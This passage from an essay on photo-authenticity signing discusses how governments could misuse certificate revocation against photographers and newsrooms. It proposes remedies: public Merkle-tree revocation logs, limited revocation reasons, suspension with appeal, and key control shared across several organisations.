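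Export rules can affect everyone who owns a particular product. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, Google had to stop supplying its apps and services for the company's new phones. If a similar rule covered signing certificates, a witness or journalist with a new phone from a restricted maker couldn't take a trusted picture of anything, even if the government wasn't targeting journalists.

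A government can also threaten a company's right to sell its products. Apple removed the New York Times app from its Chinese store in 2016, after the authorities said the app broke local rules. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Governments could similarly demand that Apple use its ability to revoke one sensor's pictures. A company with billions of dollars of sales in a country would have to weigh those sales against the interests of one photographer.

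The web cases involved whole authorities, whose removal thousands of customers would notice. Far fewer people would notice if one phone's or one newsroom's certificate were revoked. A government could attract even less attention by asking the key holder not to renew a certificate. Sony's signing licence lasts a year, and Pixel phones regularly need new certificates. If the company lets them expire, there is no revocation to find, and the photographer may blame a technical fault.

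Some orders are also secret. In early 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from new users in Britain, after press reports, based on leaks, that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. British law generally forbids companies from revealing such orders, so a less famous company might have obeyed without the public finding out.

A censor would face obstacles too. Validators that ignore revocation help forgers, but they would also still accept a picture that a government wanted to discredit. A newspaper could publish its own account of the evidence, and readers might take an official attack on a photograph as a sign that it was real. A state that is shut out can also build its own trust list. Russia started issuing website certificates in March 2022, after sanctions made it hard for some Russian sites to get them from Western authorities. If that happened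 with photographs, each side could end up with tools that rejected the other's pictures.

### Making a revocation harder to abuse

After the DigiNotar attack, Mozilla wrote that the web's security system "cannot be maintained in secrecy". The web now has public logs of the certificates that are issued, called Certificate Transparency, and Google required CNNIC to use them before it could apply again. Bitkom also wants them for qualified certificates, once Europe has its own infrastructure. A key holder could keep a similar public log of revocations.

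Such a log arranges its entries in a tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left at the top, and publishes it. Altering or deleting an entry later changes the top hash, so outsiders who kept the earlier one can detect the change. To prove that a revocation is among *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries, this is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Validators could ignore any revocation that came without this proof, so a secret revocation would have no effect.

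A log entry for revoking an authority's or a newsroom's key should give the name, the decision-maker, the reason and the cut-off date. The same detail about a single phone could help the dam's owner identify the engineer. For individuals, the log could contain only a general reason and a hash of the case file with a random number added. The phone's owner could use the hash in an appeal. The log should also count refusals to renew, because governments would otherwise use them instead of revocation.

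#### Reasons, notice and appeal

A list of permitted reasons would restrict key holders more than Mozilla's old policy did. It might include a stolen key, a false application, a proven flaw in a product and a serious failure to comply with an audit, but not what a picture shows. Legal orders need their own category, with the issuing country named. If a company can't legally name the country, an entry marked "legal order, details withheld" would at least show readers that the decision had nothing to do with security, though a strict enough secrecy law could forbid that entry too.

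Giving notice is harder, because a thief with a stolen key can do a lot of damage during a four-month warning period. A key holder could immediately stop trusting new signatures but keep trusting older pictures until it had heard from the people affected. The suspension could end automatically after 14 days unless the key holder published a decision with its reasons. This would still hurt a newsroom in the middle of an election, so a validator should label the newsroom's new pictures "signer under review" instead of treating them like forgeries.

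To regain trust, CNNIC and Entrust had to go back to the companies that had decided to withdraw it. It would be fairer to let them appeal to somebody else, such as a public supervisor, as under Article 45a, or the independent body that WITNESS has proposed. The appeal would also have to be quick, because a six-month review that is soon enough for an archive would be too late for a photographer whose picture was news for one day.

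#### More than one hand on the key

Whoever controls the key that signs a trust list can change the list, so several people could share control of the key. The internet's domain name system does this with its main key, which is kept in secure hardware at two sites. Using the key at either site requires at least three of that site's seven trusted volunteers. The volunteers come from different countries, but both sites are in the United States. Sharing control this way would make it hard for an insider to act alone, but a government could still send police to either site.

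A trust list could avoid this weakness by dividing the key among seven organisations in seven countries and requiring five to approve a permanent removal. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, a government would be able to force a removal about 0.5% of the time. But waiting for five organisations to agree could be disastrous after a break-in like DigiNotar's, so the rules could let any two suspend an authority for 14 days. On the same assumptions, a government could obtain a suspension about 42% of the time, which is another reason suspensions should not affect existing pictures.

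Three of the seven could also block the justified removal of an authority, for example if their governments relied on it. If a single company writes the software that most people use to check pictures, it can ignore the shared list and ship its own, so a government could pressure that company instead of the seven.
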